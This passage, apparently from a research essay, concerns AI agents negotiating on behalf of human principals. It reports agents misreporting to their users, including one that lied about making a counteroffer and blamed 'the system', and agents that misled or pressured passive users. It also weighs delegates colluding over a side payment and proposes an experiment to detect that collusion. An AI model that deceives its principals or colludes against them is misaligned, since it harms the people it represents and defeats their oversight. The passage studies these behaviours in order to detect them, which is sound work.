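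#### Comparing the deals they considered

If the buyer's delegate calculated in its notes that the package at 90 without a fee was worth 22 and then recommended the one worth 11, it can't claim it never thought of the better deal. The absence of such a calculation proves less, since a delegate can consider a deal without writing it down.

*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) defines breaches of an agent's legal duties as events that can be found in a log, such as exceeding its authority, revealing a secret or misreporting an offer. Under its rules, a delegate breaches the duty of loyalty if it accepts terms worse than the principal's limit. The benchmark reports the principal's gain separately, so a deal with the fee of 18 would pass the loyalty check. To catch that deal, the log would also have to include the deals that the delegate rejected or never passed on.

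#### Showing the record to the principals

In Pan and colleagues' experiment, the simulated users could read what their own agent told them but not what the two agents told each other. One user replied to every question with "I'll leave it to you". This user's agent promised to make a counteroffer but accepted the other side's proposal and blamed "the system". The lie would have been obvious if the user had been able to read the agents' exchange.

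Even a false report doesn't establish collusion, because agents also make things up when they have nothing to gain. Agents with passive users misled or pressured those users in 8.6% of negotiations, although nobody was paying the agents to do so. A record of both delegates hiding the same thing, such as the referrals, is stronger evidence.

The firms could also tell the delegates in advance that both principals will read everything. If the fee disappears, the delegates probably expected their principals to object. With human delegates, it might also disappear because people work harder when watched. There is some evidence that AI agents don't, since Pan and colleagues' agents earned no more with a passive user than with no user, though that user couldn't read the negotiation.

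### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have let two AI delegates bargain for different principals and take a side payment at the principals' expense. Zeng and Rudzicz offered agents secret tools, but the victims were rival players, not principals. Cahyono removed incentives and replaced partners, but his agents didn't bargain.

The machine example would be enough for such an experiment. Each delegate would know its own principal's figures, and every pair could use the brokerage for a fee of 18. The experimenters would randomly assign fresh pairs of delegates to four groups.

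| | Private channel | Channel that the principals can read |
|---|---|---|
| The brokerage sends the delegates clients | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| The brokerage sends them nothing | Group 3 | Group 4 |

If delegates are simply bad at bargaining, referrals should make no difference to what the principals get. If they collude, the principals should do worse in group 1 than in group 3. A smaller difference between groups 2 and 4 than between groups 1 and 3 would suggest that secrecy makes collusion easier. Zeng and Rudzicz's results suggest that the offer of referrals should be worded neutrally.

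The experiment would be small. If a principal's gain typically varies by about 6 from one negotiation to the next, 63 negotiations per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 3 in one group relative to another. Detecting an equally large difference between the effects of referrals with and without privacy would take about twice as many per group. Even then, the experiment would be less than a twentieth the size of Pan and colleagues' study.
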